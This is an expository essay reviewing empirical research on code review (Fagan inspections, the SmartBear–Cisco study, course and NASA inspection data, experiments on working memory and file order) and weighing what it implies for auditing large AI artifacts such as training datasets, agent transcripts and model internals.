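# Auditing artifacts too large to hold in mind: what code review research implies for AI audits

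## What makes an artifact too large to review

In code review, programmers other than the author read a program's source code to look for mistakes before anyone depends on the program. Software companies have done organised code reviews since the 1970s. Review mainly requires time for reading. At 200 lines an hour, a careful but ordinary pace, one person needs 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work, to read a program of a million lines.

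People now want to check far longer artifacts, such as the datasets that companies use to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These datasets contain a trillion or more tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Three English words usually make about four tokens, so a trillion tokens are about 750 billion words. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Someone who read at that speed for 2,000 hours a year would need some 26,000 years to finish the dataset. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, and even at 300 it would take about 21,000 years. Brysbaert cites an earlier review which concluded that nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding, and at 1,000 it would still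 take over 6,000 years. These are all speeds for following a text. The pace for code, 200 lines an hour or little more than three a minute, suggests that looking for mistakes takes longer.

An artifact is the thing under review. It may be a change to a program, a training dataset, or the transcript of an AI agent, which is the full record of messages, tool calls and results from the agent's work on a task. It may also be the internals of a trained model, meaning its weights (the numbers that training sets) and the activity they produce on a given input. An audit is a review meant to produce a verdict, on the whole artifact, that other people will rely on. A defect is anything in the artifact that should change the verdict, whether accidental or deliberate.

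An artifact can be too large to review in several ways. It may be too long for anyone to read in the time available. For example, checking whether each of ten million postal addresses includes a postcode is easy, and no check depends on another. At one second per address, it would still take almost 2,800 hours.

An artifact may instead be too interconnected, so that a reader cannot hold in mind all the parts that affect one another. Suppose a machine has thirty switches, and a single page lists forty rules about them, such as "if switch 4 is on, switch 11 must be off". The page takes three minutes to read, and each rule is easy to understand. But it is hard to tell whether any setting of the switches obeys all forty rules, because there are more than a billion settings and a conflict may involve a dozen rules that look harmless individually.

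An artifact may also be so obscure that someone can read all of it and still not understand it. The source code of the 1999 video game *Quake III Arena* contains the line `i = 0x5f3759df - ( i >> 1 );`, one step in a fast way of estimating one divided by the square root of a number. A programmer can see within seconds that it halves `i` and subtracts the result from a constant, but couldn't tell from the line alone why that constant works or whether one of its digits was wrong.

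Each sense of "too large" needs a different remedy. Hiring more readers shortens the work of checking the addresses, but it doesn't help with the switches, because one person has to consider the rules together. Neither more readers nor better notes will help with the constant, which a reviewer needs a derivation or a test to check. Many real artifacts are too large in more than one sense, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

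### From inspection to modern code review

Before the 1970s, programmers checked one another's work informally, if at all (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, 2026). In 1976, Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* described the formal procedure in use at IBM, which he called inspection.

A typical inspection team has four people. The moderator runs the inspection and should be a competent programmer, preferably from an unrelated project. The designer produced the program's design, the coder turned the design into code, and the tester writes or runs the tests. The team does not look at code until it compiles without errors. Fagan called such conditions exit criteria, because work must meet them to leave one stage for the next. According to Kamalı and colleagues, his later work added criteria for entering the inspection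 itself.

Each member first studies the material alone, using checklists and a ranking of the errors found in recent inspections. At the team meeting, a reader, usually the coder, paraphrases the material aloud, covering every piece of logic and following every branch at least once, while the others raise questions. They pursue a question only until they recognise an error. The moderator notes the error, classifies it by type and severity, and moves on, because the meeting is for finding errors, not fixing them. Afterwards the designer or coder fixes every error in the moderator's written report, and the moderator checks the fixes. If the fixes change more than five percent of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

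Inspection is slow by design. For systems programming, such as work on an operating system, Fagan gave rates of 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting. He advised sessions of no more than two hours, because teams found fewer errors after that and recovered after doing other work for a while. At his rates, a thousand lines would take each of the four people nearly fifteen hours, and the million-line program would take about 29 person-years, not counting repairs. At the insurer Aetna, though, inspections of a program of 4,439 statements caught 82 percent of all the errors found by the end of its first six months in use.

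Kamalı and colleagues trace the decline of review meetings, the first part of the process to be dropped, to studies in the 1990s. One found that reviewers spotted most defects while preparing alone, and another that groups with and without meetings did about equally well. Meanwhile, open-source contributors on different continents were reviewing each other's work by email. Web-based tools followed, along with the practice researchers call modern code review. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes it as informal, tool-based, asynchronous (participants need not be present at the same time) and focused on changes to code. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021) describes a typical process in which an author submits a change with a description. One or more reviewers read the change on their own, write comments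 and discuss them with the author, then accept the change, reject it or send it back for another round.

As reviews became less formal, the changes under review also became smaller. Sadowski and colleagues analysed about nine million reviewed changes at Google and found a median of 24 modified lines, one reviewer, and less than four hours from start to finish. They cite a median of 263 lines at Lucent, a telecommunications company whose reviewers had held traditional inspections. The purpose of review also broadened. Google introduced it chiefly to make programmers write code that others could understand, and only 2 of 44 engineers who answered a survey about a recent change said that the comments had found a bug. At Microsoft, Bird and Bacchelli found in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* that catching defects was still the main motive for review but accounted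 for less of it than people expected.

Modern code reviewers almost always read a small change to a program, often one they already know, rather than a large program in full. Over the years, these small readings accumulate. An auditor who receives a finished dataset or a trained model has no such history to build on. Even for code, Kamalı and colleagues describe review as a growing bottleneck, because AI assistants speed up the writing of code while the code they produce goes through more rounds of review than human-written code.

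### Measuring a review

The five lines below should tell whether a user's session has expired, thirty seconds after it began.

```
1  TIMEOUT = 30                    # in seconds
2  def elapsed(start, now):        # in milliseconds
3      return start - now
4  def expired(start, now):
5      return elapsed(start, now) > TIMEOUT
```

Line 3 contains a local defect, one that a reader can see without looking elsewhere. It calculates elapsed time by subtracting the later moment from the earlier one. A second defect spans several lines. Line 1 gives the limit in seconds, line 2 gives the elapsed time in milliseconds, and line 5 compares them as if they were in the same unit. If only line 3 is fixed, sessions will expire after thirty milliseconds.

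That is a delocalized defect, which a reader can see only by combining knowledge of several separate parts. *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation* (Dunsmore, Roper and Wood, 2000) applied the word to many of the defects that had proved hard to find in an inspection experiment. The paper studied object-oriented code, which programmers build from many units that call one another. All the parts fit on one screen in this example, but in a working system line 1 might be in a settings file, and lines 2 and 3 in a library that someone else wrote years ago.

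Suppose a reviewer reads all five lines in six minutes and reports only the mistake on line 3. Coverage, the share of the artifact that someone has read, is 100 percent. Effectiveness, the share of the defects present that the review finds, is 50 percent. Efficiency, the number of defects found per hour of review, is ten. The review rate, the amount read per hour, is 50 lines. If the reviewer had skimmed the code in two minutes and found the same mistake, efficiency would have tripled, but effectiveness would still be 50 percent. A manager with a thousand changes to review may care most about efficiency, but an auditor has to care about effectiveness because a single missed defect can make the verdict wrong.

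Unfortunately effectiveness is also the harder one to measure, because nobody knows how many defects a real artifact contains. Experimenters get round this by planting some, as Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli did in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*. Fagan had only the errors that had come to light so far, so his 82 percent at Aetna is an upper limit. Any error still hidden after six months would lower it. (Fagan's own name for this share was "error detection efficiency", which in later usage is effectiveness.)

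### Working memory, chunks and modules

Working memory is the small store in which a person holds and combines items while thinking. Baum and colleagues give the example of a reader working out which earlier word a pronoun refers to. Working memory holds only a few separate items, but people can fit more into it by chunking, or combining several items into one. A beginner reading line 5 has to keep track of a function, two inputs, a comparison and a constant, while an experienced programmer reads "has it been too long?" and holds one item. That chunk leaves out the units, which is where the defect is. To find it, a reviewer must have seconds and milliseconds in mind at the same time. Baum and colleagues tested whether people with more working memory find more defects of this kind, using 50 participants, most of them professional developers.

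Programmers can also do some of the chunking in advance, by dividing a program into modules. A module is a part that other people can understand and judge through its interface, a short description of what it offers and what it needs. Other parts of the program may rely only on what the interface describes. A good interface can turn a delocalized defect into a local one. For example, the interface of `elapsed` might be "returns the time since `start`, in milliseconds". With that sentence and a similar one for `TIMEOUT`, a reviewer of lines 4 and 5 could catch the clash of units without opening either of the other files.

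### The argument from code to AI audits

The case for building AI audits on the experience of code reviewers runs in five steps.

1. Reviewers find a smaller share of the defects as the artifact grows.
2. The cause is a limit of people, and not a peculiarity of code.
3. Dividing code into modules restores detection.
4. People can divide model internals, transcripts and datasets in the same way.
5. Audits of these artifacts should therefore consist of small, bounded reviews.

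Steps 1 and 3 are claims about code, which experiments and company records can test directly. Step 2 extends the argument beyond software. If reviewers do worse on large changes because programmers write them in a hurry, or because review tools display them badly, then we can't conclude anything about datasets. The remedy also depends on which human limit is responsible. A reviewer who runs out of patience needs a break or a colleague, while one who runs out of working memory needs the material divided better. Modules are especially important only if the limit is working memory.

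Step 4 requires modules, and the pieces of an artifact count as modules only if a reviewer judging one piece needs just a short description of the others. Cutting a dataset into files of a thousand documents, or a transcript into pages, doesn't ensure this. Programmers organize their code with this requirement in mind, but a network's weights aren't arranged for a reader. An agent's four-hundredth action may make sense only to a reviewer who has seen the details of its twelfth.

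Step 5 also requires that verdicts about the parts add up to a verdict about the whole. Suppose one reviewer gets line 1 of the program above, another gets lines 2 and 3, and a third gets lines 4 and 5, all without interfaces. Together they cover the whole program. The second reviewer will probably report line 3, and the other two can truthfully pass what they have read, but the sessions will still expire after thirty milliseconds.

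## How detection changes with review size and speed

Programmers have a rule of thumb never to review more than 400 lines at once, which reflects the claim that reviewers find a smaller share of the defects in larger artifacts. The older rules for formal inspections limited speed and time rather than size. Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, lists a typical set. Inspectors should prepare at about 100 lines of code an hour and never faster than 200. The meeting should cover about 125 lines an hour, never more than 250, and last no longer than two hours. These limits let a meeting cover about 250 lines at the normal pace and 500 at most.

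To read a change five times as long, a reviewer must read five times as fast, spend five times as long, or do some of each. If the reviewer then misses more defects, the cause may be haste, fatigue, or size itself, since a larger change has more parts to relate to one another. Splitting the change into smaller pieces is necessary only if the cause is size itself.

### The Cisco study

The 400-line rule comes from SmartBear, which sells code review software. In May 2006 it completed a ten-month study at Cisco Systems. During the study, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to MeetingPlace, a teleconferencing product, before it entered the shared code. SmartBear's summary for the website CM Crossroads reports 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. The average review therefore covered 1,280 lines, more than three times the limit SmartBear later recommended.

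The developers used SmartBear's own tool, which timed each review and let reviewers log defects as they went. SmartBear did not fully trust these logs. According to Conley's *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a blog post that quotes the study at length, the analysts picked 300 reviews at random and counted the defects by reading the discussions. They counted as a defect any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, including reworded comments as well as corrected calculations. On average, reviewers found 32 defects per thousand lines. They found none in 61 percent of the reviews and between 10 and 130 per thousand lines in the others. In reviews of fewer than 200 lines, the rate was often several times the average.

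The CM Crossroads article also mentions a random sample of 300, but describes it as reviews of code that its author had annotated beforehand. The counts can't have come from those reviews because, according to the passages Conley quotes, reviewers found no more than 30 defects per thousand lines in any annotated review. Either SmartBear drew two samples of the same size or one of the descriptions is wrong.

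SmartBear concluded from its charts that 200 lines is a good limit for one review and 400 the maximum, and that nobody should read faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. Above 450 lines an hour, the number of defects per line was below average in 87 percent of cases. SmartBear then reasoned that if nobody should review more than 400 lines, or go faster than 400 lines an hour, nobody should review for more than an hour. This doesn't follow, because a reviewer who spends two hours on 400 lines breaks neither limit, and reading 400 lines within the speed limit takes at least an hour. SmartBear did have other grounds for the one-hour limit, including a sharp drop in its own data after about an hour.

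### Why defects per line are weak evidence

The chart behind the 400-line rule plots the defects found per thousand lines, or defect density, against the number of lines under review. SmartBear treated density as a measure of effectiveness. The two are related as follows:

defects found per line = defects present per line × effectiveness

Nobody knew how many defects the Cisco code contained, so the number found per line could have fallen in larger changes because reviewers caught a smaller share of the defects or because there were fewer per line to find. Large changes may include long stretches of renamed, moved or generated code that are unlikely to contain defects, while a ten-line change may be a fix that is easy to get wrong. Defect density would then fall as changes got larger even if reviewers caught the same share of defects in both.

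Small reviews can also reach defect densities that large ones can't. One defect is 100 per thousand lines in a ten-line change but only 1 per thousand in a thousand-line change. When most reviews find nothing and many of the others find only a few defects, some of the smallest changes will almost inevitably have very high densities.

Even if every change had the same number of defects per line, so that the curve did track effectiveness, it wouldn't show why effectiveness falls. A reviewer who finds ten defects an hour and always stops after an hour would find 50 defects per thousand lines in a 200-line change, but only 10 per thousand in a 1,000-line change. If the code contains 60 defects per thousand lines, that is 10 of the 12 defects in the small change and 10 of the 60 in the large one. Effectiveness drops from 83 percent to 17 percent, though the reviewer finds defects at the same rate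 both times. Five hours on the large change at that rate would bring effectiveness back to 83 percent. Splitting the change into five pieces and spending an hour on each would do the same, but only because it adds four hours of reading, so the remedy could be more time rather than smaller pieces.

In 94 percent of the reviews SmartBear studied, people found fewer than 20 defects an hour whatever the size of the change, and SmartBear called the hourly rate constant. It also found no clear relation between the size of a change and how fast people read it. Defects per line are defects per hour divided by lines per hour, so if neither of those varied with size, defects per line should not have varied either. Probably both varied somewhat, and scatter in the data hid it. SmartBear did note that a few small reviews had especially high hourly rates. We can't tell from the data whether people gave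 large changes too little time or used the time less well.

SmartBear itself interpreted defect density in different ways. When reviewers reported few defects per line in large changes, it concluded that they had missed many, but it attributed low density in annotated changes to authors noticing their own mistakes while writing the notes, which left little to find. It checked the second conclusion against a sample of the discussions, and saw reviewers arguing with the notes. In an interview with the magazine Dr. Dobb's, SmartBear's founder, Jason Cohen, recommended using density to spot risky code, and said that teams review such code with extra care and call out every little thing. Any of these interpretations may be right in a given case, but density alone isn't enough to determine which.

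SmartBear also had an interest in the result. It supplied the tool, analysed the data and published the findings in its own book, and no team at Cisco reviewed the same code by another method. This is no reason to think the data are false, but the claims grew stronger in the company's marketing. SmartBear has advertised a white paper by stating that density is "almost zero after 400" lines. Its *Best Practices for Code Review* promises that spending 60 to 90 minutes on 200 to 400 lines will reveal 70 to 90 percent of the defects. The page gives no source for this figure, which the Cisco study could not have provided without knowing how many defects the code contained. Atlassian's *Code review best practices* repeats the 200-to-400-line advice and credits it to Cisco, so a reader would not learn that a vendor of review tools was involved.

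### Reading speed and the share of defects found

Better evidence on speed comes from the Personal Software Process, a training course in which a programmer writes up to ten short programs, such as one that sorts a list, and records every defect and the stage at which it was found. From the seventh program on, the programmer reviews the design and then the code before compiling it. Because later stages expose defects that the review missed, researchers can estimate the review's effectiveness by dividing the number of defects it found by the number ever found. Like Fagan's figure for Aetna, this estimate is an upper limit.

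Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of these programs, one of 371 and one of 246. They used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed, and mixed models, which also allow for differences between individuals. After adjusting for developers' ability and other features of the work, they still found that slower reviews caught a larger share of the defects. At 200 lines an hour or less, developers found nearly two-thirds of the known defects in design reviews and more than half in code reviews.

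Paulk's earlier dissertation gives more detail on data from the same course. Paulk controlled for program size, time spent writing, and ability, which he judged by the quality of each programmer's first three programs, written before reviews began. In code reviews, each extra hour of reading per thousand lines was associated with an increase of two to four percentage points in the share of defects found. A programmer who slowed from 400 lines an hour to 200 would spend two and a half more hours per thousand lines, and so might gain a useful but modest five to ten points. Ability, size, writing time and review speed together explained only 8 to 10 percent of the variation between code reviews.

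The dissertation also compares reviews that exceeded the recommended speed with reviews that kept to it. The last row covers a different setting, a mature maintenance project where teams held formal inspections.

| Reviews | Share of known defects found, faster than the limit | Share found, within the limit | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own designs, programs in C | 48% | 67% | Yes |
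| Own designs, programs in C++ | 50% | 57% | No |
| Own code in C | 42% | 52% | Yes |
| Own code in C++ | 44% | 53% | Yes |
| Team inspections of code | 72% | 61% | No |

The limit was 200 lines an hour for the course and 250 for the team inspections. In the maintenance project, 31 of 162 inspections exceeded the limit. They appear to have caught a slightly larger share of bugs than the rest, although the difference could be due to chance. Paulk suggests that the project had so many other checks that a lapse in one made little difference. That may explain why almost no bugs reached users, but not why the faster inspections caught as large a share as the slower ones.

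The course data also have weaknesses. Programmers chose how fast to read, and those who read slowly may be thorough in ways that their first three programs didn't reveal. Finding more defects may also have made reviews slower, rather than the reverse, because dealing with each defect takes time. And the programmers were checking work they had just written, so they already knew what every part was for, which an auditor has to find out.

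Records from NASA partly support the recommended speeds. Shull and Seaman (2008), in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, gathered data on 2,529 inspections from 81 projects. Because the teams had inspected requirements, designs and test plans as well as code, NASA measured speed in pages per hour of meeting. Before 1995, the 115 inspections within the agency's recommended range found an average of 15.6 defects, against 7.4 for the 355 outside it. From 1995 on, only 23 inspections kept to the range, and they found an average of 4.4 defects, against 4.1 for those outside it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

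The newer inspections also seemed to show a benefit until Shull and Seaman corrected an error in the data. Some NASA centres had entered the meeting's total person-hours as its length, which made their teams look slower than they were. Across both periods, inspections at the recommended speed found more defects, both in total and per page, but fewer per hour of work. Again, Shull and Seaman knew only how many defects the teams found, so the documents that teams read slowly may have contained more defects to begin with.

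### What happened after 330,343 reviews

Some defects missed in review are repaired later. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for such repairs in 182 open-source projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They collected 330,343 accepted pull requests, which are sets of changes proposed to a project. Each had at least one reviewer and changed two or more files. They found 756,814 cases in which a later pull request changed one of the same files.

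For each file, they looked at the next pull request that changed it. If the message for any of its edits to that file contained a word such as "bug", "fix" or "crash", they labelled the file as having had a latent bug, meaning one that the earlier review had let through. By this test, 57.5 percent of the files had latent bugs.

Their clearest result on size is that each additional file in a pull request cut the odds that a given file received any comment by about 8.7 percent. These cuts compound. If a file has an even chance of a comment in a request of two files, its chance under the model falls to 32 percent in a request of ten files and 16 percent in a request of twenty. Reviewers would then comment on about three files whether the request had ten or twenty. Among files that did receive comments, the number of comments also fell slightly, by 1.7 percent for each added file. A reviewer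 may read a file carefully without commenting, but it's hard to believe that reviewers read every file in a large request as closely as they read the files in a small one.

The later bugs, by contrast, were least common in pull requests of about ten files. Over 60 percent of files had latent bugs in requests with two or three files, compared with 35.1 percent in requests with exactly ten and over 59 percent in requests with more than twenty. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a very small change leaves out context the reviewer needs, while a very large one spreads the reviewer's attention too thinly. They don't recommend aiming for ten files. The overall association is weak, with a Cramér's V of 0.095, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Their tests also pool all the projects, so a few projects that routinely make sound ten-file changes could account for much of the dip.

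For requests of the same size, files with latent bugs had 17 percent higher odds of having received a review comment. Among files that received comments, those with latent bugs had about 6 percent more of them. Commenting may still help, because reviewers may comment most on the most difficult files, which might have turned out worse without the comments. But a manager can't treat a long discussion as proof that a file is sound.

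A file's position in the list mattered very little. GitHub lists files alphabetically. The share of files with latent bugs rose from 56.7 percent among files listed first to 61.5 percent among those listed thirtieth. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, only 42 percent of reviewers said they reviewed files in the order shown on the screen.

How much these results tell us about reviewing depends on how well the label identifies bugs that reviewers missed. Two experienced developers checked 384 of the messages and agreed almost entirely with the researchers' sorting, which confirms that the messages describe bug fixes, but not that the bugs were in the changes the earlier reviewers had read. The later fix may have repaired a much older mistake or adapted the file to a new requirement. The rate of 57.5 percent suggests that the label includes a lot of ordinary maintenance. Rahman and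 colleagues acknowledge these problems and say that they did not control for each file's complexity or how often it was changed. That could matter most for the smallest requests. A two-file request is often a quick repair to code that is already causing problems, and the next change to that code may well be another repair, however good the review was.

Later fixes also share the basic fault of defect density, in mirror image:

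defects left per line = defects present per line × (1 − effectiveness)

The low number of later bugs in changes of about ten files could mean that reviewers do their best work at that size, or that authors do. The Cisco analysts counted the defects reviewers found, while Rahman and colleagues counted those that seemed to remain. Estimating effectiveness requires both counts for the same change. The training course recorded both, so its few hundred exercises are better evidence on effectiveness than the much larger collections from Cisco and GitHub.

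### Separating size, speed and session length

Of the three possible causes, session length has the least support in these records. Fagan saw a decline after two hours, and SmartBear reported one after one hour. At NASA, however, the 36 inspections with meetings of over two hours found an average of 23.6 defects, compared with 7.1 for the 644 with shorter meetings. They also found more defects per page. Shull and Seaman suspect that some of these long meetings were really several short ones that the teams had recorded as one. The long meetings did yield fewer defects per hour of work, which could be because reviewers tire or because they find the easy defects first. Neither explanation implies that a reviewer who is still finding defects should end the review after an hour.

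There is little evidence that size alone, apart from speed, makes reviews less effective. Paulk found no significant effect of program size on effectiveness in the course data, the maintenance project, or a third project with fifteen modules of up to 1,154 lines. The course exercises were all short, and the fifteen-module project is too small to prove much, so these results can't rule out a serious effect in changes of several thousand lines. Paulk also cites a 1993 study by Weller in which preparation speed and familiarity with the product mattered most. The amount of material in one meeting also mattered for designs, but not for code. The best sign of trouble in large reviews is that comments on GitHub become sparser as changes grow, but this would happen whether reviewers lost track of a large change or gave it no more time than a small one.

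Reading speed is the best supported of the three. In the course data, slower readers found a larger share of the known defects when ability and size were held fixed. In the fifteen-module project, slower work tended to be more effective in three of the four kinds of review. The older NASA records and the Cisco charts show the same pattern, though the charts are weak evidence. The maintenance project and the newer NASA inspections show no benefit from slower reading, and no study here assigned people to read fast or slowly, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

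This supports only a weaker form of step 1 in the argument about AI audits. Under ordinary working conditions, reviewers probably find a smaller share of the defects in large changes, because they seldom give a large change proportionally more time. But at 200 lines an hour, a 1,000-line change takes five hours, and none of these records shows that a reviewer who spent five hours on it would find a smaller share than one who spent them on five 200-line changes. Testing that would require planting defects, varying the size of the change and letting reviewers take as long as they need.

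## Why larger reviews find less

Step 2 of the argument about AI audits is that reviewers miss more in large artifacts because of a human limit, not something peculiar to code. Several limits could be responsible, and each would produce a different pattern of misses and require a different remedy.

| Possible cause | Defects that reviewers should miss more often | What should help |
|---|---|---|
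| Overloaded working memory | Delocalized ones, where many parts affect one another | Keeping related parts together |
| Attention that falls along the reading order | Those near the end | Giving different reviewers different orders |
| Less effort per part | All kinds, throughout a large artifact | More time |
| Rarity of defects | All kinds, wherever defects are scarce | Making reviewers expect defects |

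People could miss defects because defects are rare, whatever the size of the artifact. Rarity can explain why larger reviews find less only if larger artifacts contain fewer defects for their length.

### Fifty developers and three changes

Baum and colleagues came close to running an experiment that would separate the effect of size from the effect of haste. They planted defects in real changes to jEdit, a text editor for programmers, and let people review for as long as they liked. Each participant read a small change and then two large ones in random order, on a web page that showed the old and new code side by side. The researchers asked them to look only for mistakes that would make the program work incorrectly. Of the 92 people who finished the small review, 50 finished all three.

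| | Small change | Large change A | Large change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Defects (delocalized) | 3 (1) | 9 (2) | 10 (3) |
| Average share of defects found | 59% | 35% | 35% |
| Average review time | 8.5 minutes | 23.9 minutes | 26.9 minutes |
| Lines per hour, from the average time | 219 | 1,233 | 520 |

Some defects are harder to find than others, so Baum and colleagues also made the comparison using only one kind, swapped arguments, which are two values passed to a function in the wrong order. The small change let users rearrange the columns of a file list. One line passed a column's new position and then its old one to a function that expected the old position first. To see the mistake, a reviewer has to compare that line with the function's definition in the other file.

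Of the 50 participants, 38 (76 percent) noticed this swap. Large change A contained two swaps. Of the 25 people who read A before the other large change, 9 (36 percent) noticed one swap and 8 (32 percent) noticed the other. Of the 25 who read A last, 10 (40 percent) and 8 (32 percent) did. All four shares were significantly lower than for the small change. Tiredness probably explains little of the drop, since people who read A last did about as well as those who read it earlier. But everyone read the small change first, when they were freshest.

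### Working memory and scattered defects

Swapped arguments are delocalized defects, a concept that grew out of research on how programmers understand code they did not write. In *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, Letovsky and Soloway (1986) warned that programmers maintaining a program can misunderstand it if they rely only on local clues. A plan is, roughly, the way a program achieves some purpose, and a delocalized plan is one whose pieces lie in separate places. For example, a program may open a file in one module and close it in another, and someone who reads only the first module can't tell whether the file ever gets closed.

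*Whorf* (Brade, Guzdial and colleagues, 1992) reports that programmers look for related pieces of code as they need them. This saves a great deal of reading, but a programmer who works this way looks up another part only after suspecting that it matters. A defect spread across several parts may raise no suspicion, because each part looks correct on its own.

Haste is unlikely to be the main reason the inspectors studied by Dunsmore and colleagues had trouble with such defects. They read at the recommended pace of about 100 lines an hour, and they were third-year students who had never inspected code before, according to *Practical Code Inspection for Object-Oriented Systems* by Dunsmore, Roper and Wood. Dunsmore and colleagues later designed a reading technique for such defects, but Baum and colleagues report that it had no significant influence on effectiveness.

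A larger change also has more combinations of parts in which a delocalized defect can occur. A change with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of parts. Baum's small change had 3 parts and 3 pairs, while the large ones had 15 and 21 parts, or 105 and 210 pairs. The parts in most pairs are unrelated, but a reviewer doesn't know in advance which ones are related. If a change has five times as many parts and the reviewer spends five times as long on it, each pair gets only about a fifth as much time. Reviewing at a constant number of lines per hour may therefore be enough to find local defects in a large change but not delocalized ones.

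To find out whether working memory matters, Baum and colleagues gave 45 of the participants a test that required remembering letters while solving sums. They then compared the scores with the number of defects each person had found, using Kendall's tau, a statistic based on every pair of participants. Tau is 1 if the person with the better memory score always found more defects, −1 if that person always found fewer, and 0 if the two outcomes were equally common.

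Kendall's tau between working memory score and the number of delocalized defects found was 0.24. Ignoring ties, this means that in about 62 percent of pairs of reviewers, the one with the higher score found more of these defects. For local defects, tau was −0.01, so there was essentially no association. High scorers varied a lot in how many delocalized defects they found, and Baum and colleagues suggest that a good working memory is necessary for finding many of them but doesn't guarantee it.

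Overload would produce this pattern, but two further tests did not confirm that overload is the cause. If large changes overload people, the performance of those with less working memory should drop the most when they move from a small change to a large one. Baum and colleagues looked for this effect and found nothing close to statistical significance.

Overload should also make the order of the parts matter, because related parts are easier to hold in mind together when they are next to each other. For each large change, the researchers prepared orders that grouped related parts and orders that scattered them. Reviewers found a median of 10.1 defects an hour with the grouped orders and 7.0 with the scattered ones, but a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. The experiment was too small to settle the matter. The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants,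 but only 50 remained, and because people had dropped out unevenly, those 50 had to be analysed in three separate groups. Still, 26 participants called the scattered order more complicated and 13 said the opposite, so order may well make some difference.

Working memory limits aren't specific to code. If overload is the cause, it should affect anyone who must combine distant parts, such as an auditor checking whether an agent's final report agrees with a test result from several hundred steps earlier. It shouldn't affect someone checking postal addresses for missing postcodes, however many there are, because they can check each address separately.

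### Less time for each part

Review time predicted the number of defects found better than anything else in Baum's data, including experience and working memory. The three changes contained 22 defects, and every extra 15 minutes of review was associated with finding about one more. Even for delocalized defects, the number found correlated more strongly with review time (tau = 0.44) than with working memory.

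Reviewers also spent less time per line on the large changes. They read the small change at about 220 lines an hour, change B more than twice as fast, and change A more than five times as fast. Change A contained a lot of code that the author had only moved, which may need less attention. Still, the reviewers sped up without anyone hurrying them.

Effort seems to have fallen during the session too. On average, participants spent 30 minutes on the first large change they read and found 3.7 defects, then spent 21 minutes on the second and found 3.0. Time fell by 31 percent and defects by only 19 percent, so people found at least as many defects per minute on the second change but stopped sooner.

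Effort also seems to matter. Most participants took part online, but a team from one software company did the reviews one at a time in a quiet room. The team found 43 percent of the defects, compared with 36 percent for the others, even though its members tended to have slightly lower memory scores. Baum and colleagues saw signs that the team was more motivated, but its greater practice at reviewing may also have helped.

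None of this proves that more time would have closed the gap, since finding more defects may have made some reviews longer. Baum and colleagues could not tell whether reviewers of the large changes were overloaded despite trying hard, or put in too little effort.

When a reviewer misses a defect in a large change, the remedy depends on whether the cause was too little effort or overload. If it was too little effort, a manager can ask for more hours, and the reviewer can still compare any two parts because the whole change is in view. If it was overload, more hours may achieve little, and the manager needs to split the change. But a split helps the reviewer find swapped arguments only if the function and the line that calls it are in the same piece, or if an interface states the order of the arguments. Otherwise the split makes a defect that was already hard to find impossible to find, because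 no reviewer can see the mismatch from one piece.

Step 2 holds whether the limit is patience or working memory, since both are limits of people. But the case for modules in step 3 relies on working memory, for which the evidence is weaker. Both limits may well contribute. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) reports that reviewers in the Chromium OS project were more likely to miss a security defect when a change covered more directories and more likely to catch it when they took longer.

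Too little effort is likely to be a problem in any kind of audit. *Errors in visual search* reports that in experiments where people search pictures for an object, misses seem almost random when the object is clearly visible. It may be hard to reduce such misses without taking more time and paying more attention.

### The last file in the list

Many reviewers start at the top of the list of files. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether a defect is harder to find at the bottom. They planted two defects in a change of five files, each 44 to 63 lines long, and asked 106 participants, most of them software developers, to review it. In one file, the code gave a discount only to customers at membership levels 3 and 4, although a comment specified levels 2 to 4. In another, a missing `break` statement made the program add two shipping surcharges instead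 of one to orders sent to the UK. The discount file came first and the shipping file last for 56 participants, and the researchers swapped the two files for the other 50.

Thirty-four of the 56 people who had the discount defect in the first file found it (61 percent), compared with 18 of the 50 who had it in the last file (36 percent). The chance of finding it was therefore about 41 percent lower in the last file. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) describes the chance as 64 percent lower, but that figure is the drop in the odds, which are the number of people who found the defect divided by the number who didn't.

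Reviewers found the shipping defect 52 percent of the time when it was in the first file and 43 percent when it was in the last, a difference that could be due to chance. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that position matters less for this defect, a missing `break`, because programmers recognise it as a familiar pattern, while finding the discount defect requires carefully comparing the comment with the code. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. With about 50 people in each group, chance could also explain why detection fell by 25 percentage points for the discount defect and only 9 for the shipping defect.

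Overloaded working memory doesn't easily explain this result. Reviewers could see each defect within a single file, and the researchers made sure the first and last files were unconnected. Fregnan and colleagues propose that reviewers may exhaust their working memory before they reach the end, but in Baum's experiment working memory made no difference to finding local defects. Fregnan and colleagues also suggest attention decrement, the tendency to pay less attention to later items in a sequence.

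The time spent on each file could also be a reason. The first file was on participants' screens for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. But total review time did not predict who found either defect, so how people divide their time may matter as much as the total.

Most participants did not believe position had affected them. Even for the discount defect, 73 percent said it hadn't. In the survey behind *Breaking the Alphabet*, however, 64 percent of reviewers thought the order of files had affected, or might have affected, their ability to find bugs. One wrote that "files starting with later letters get less attention".

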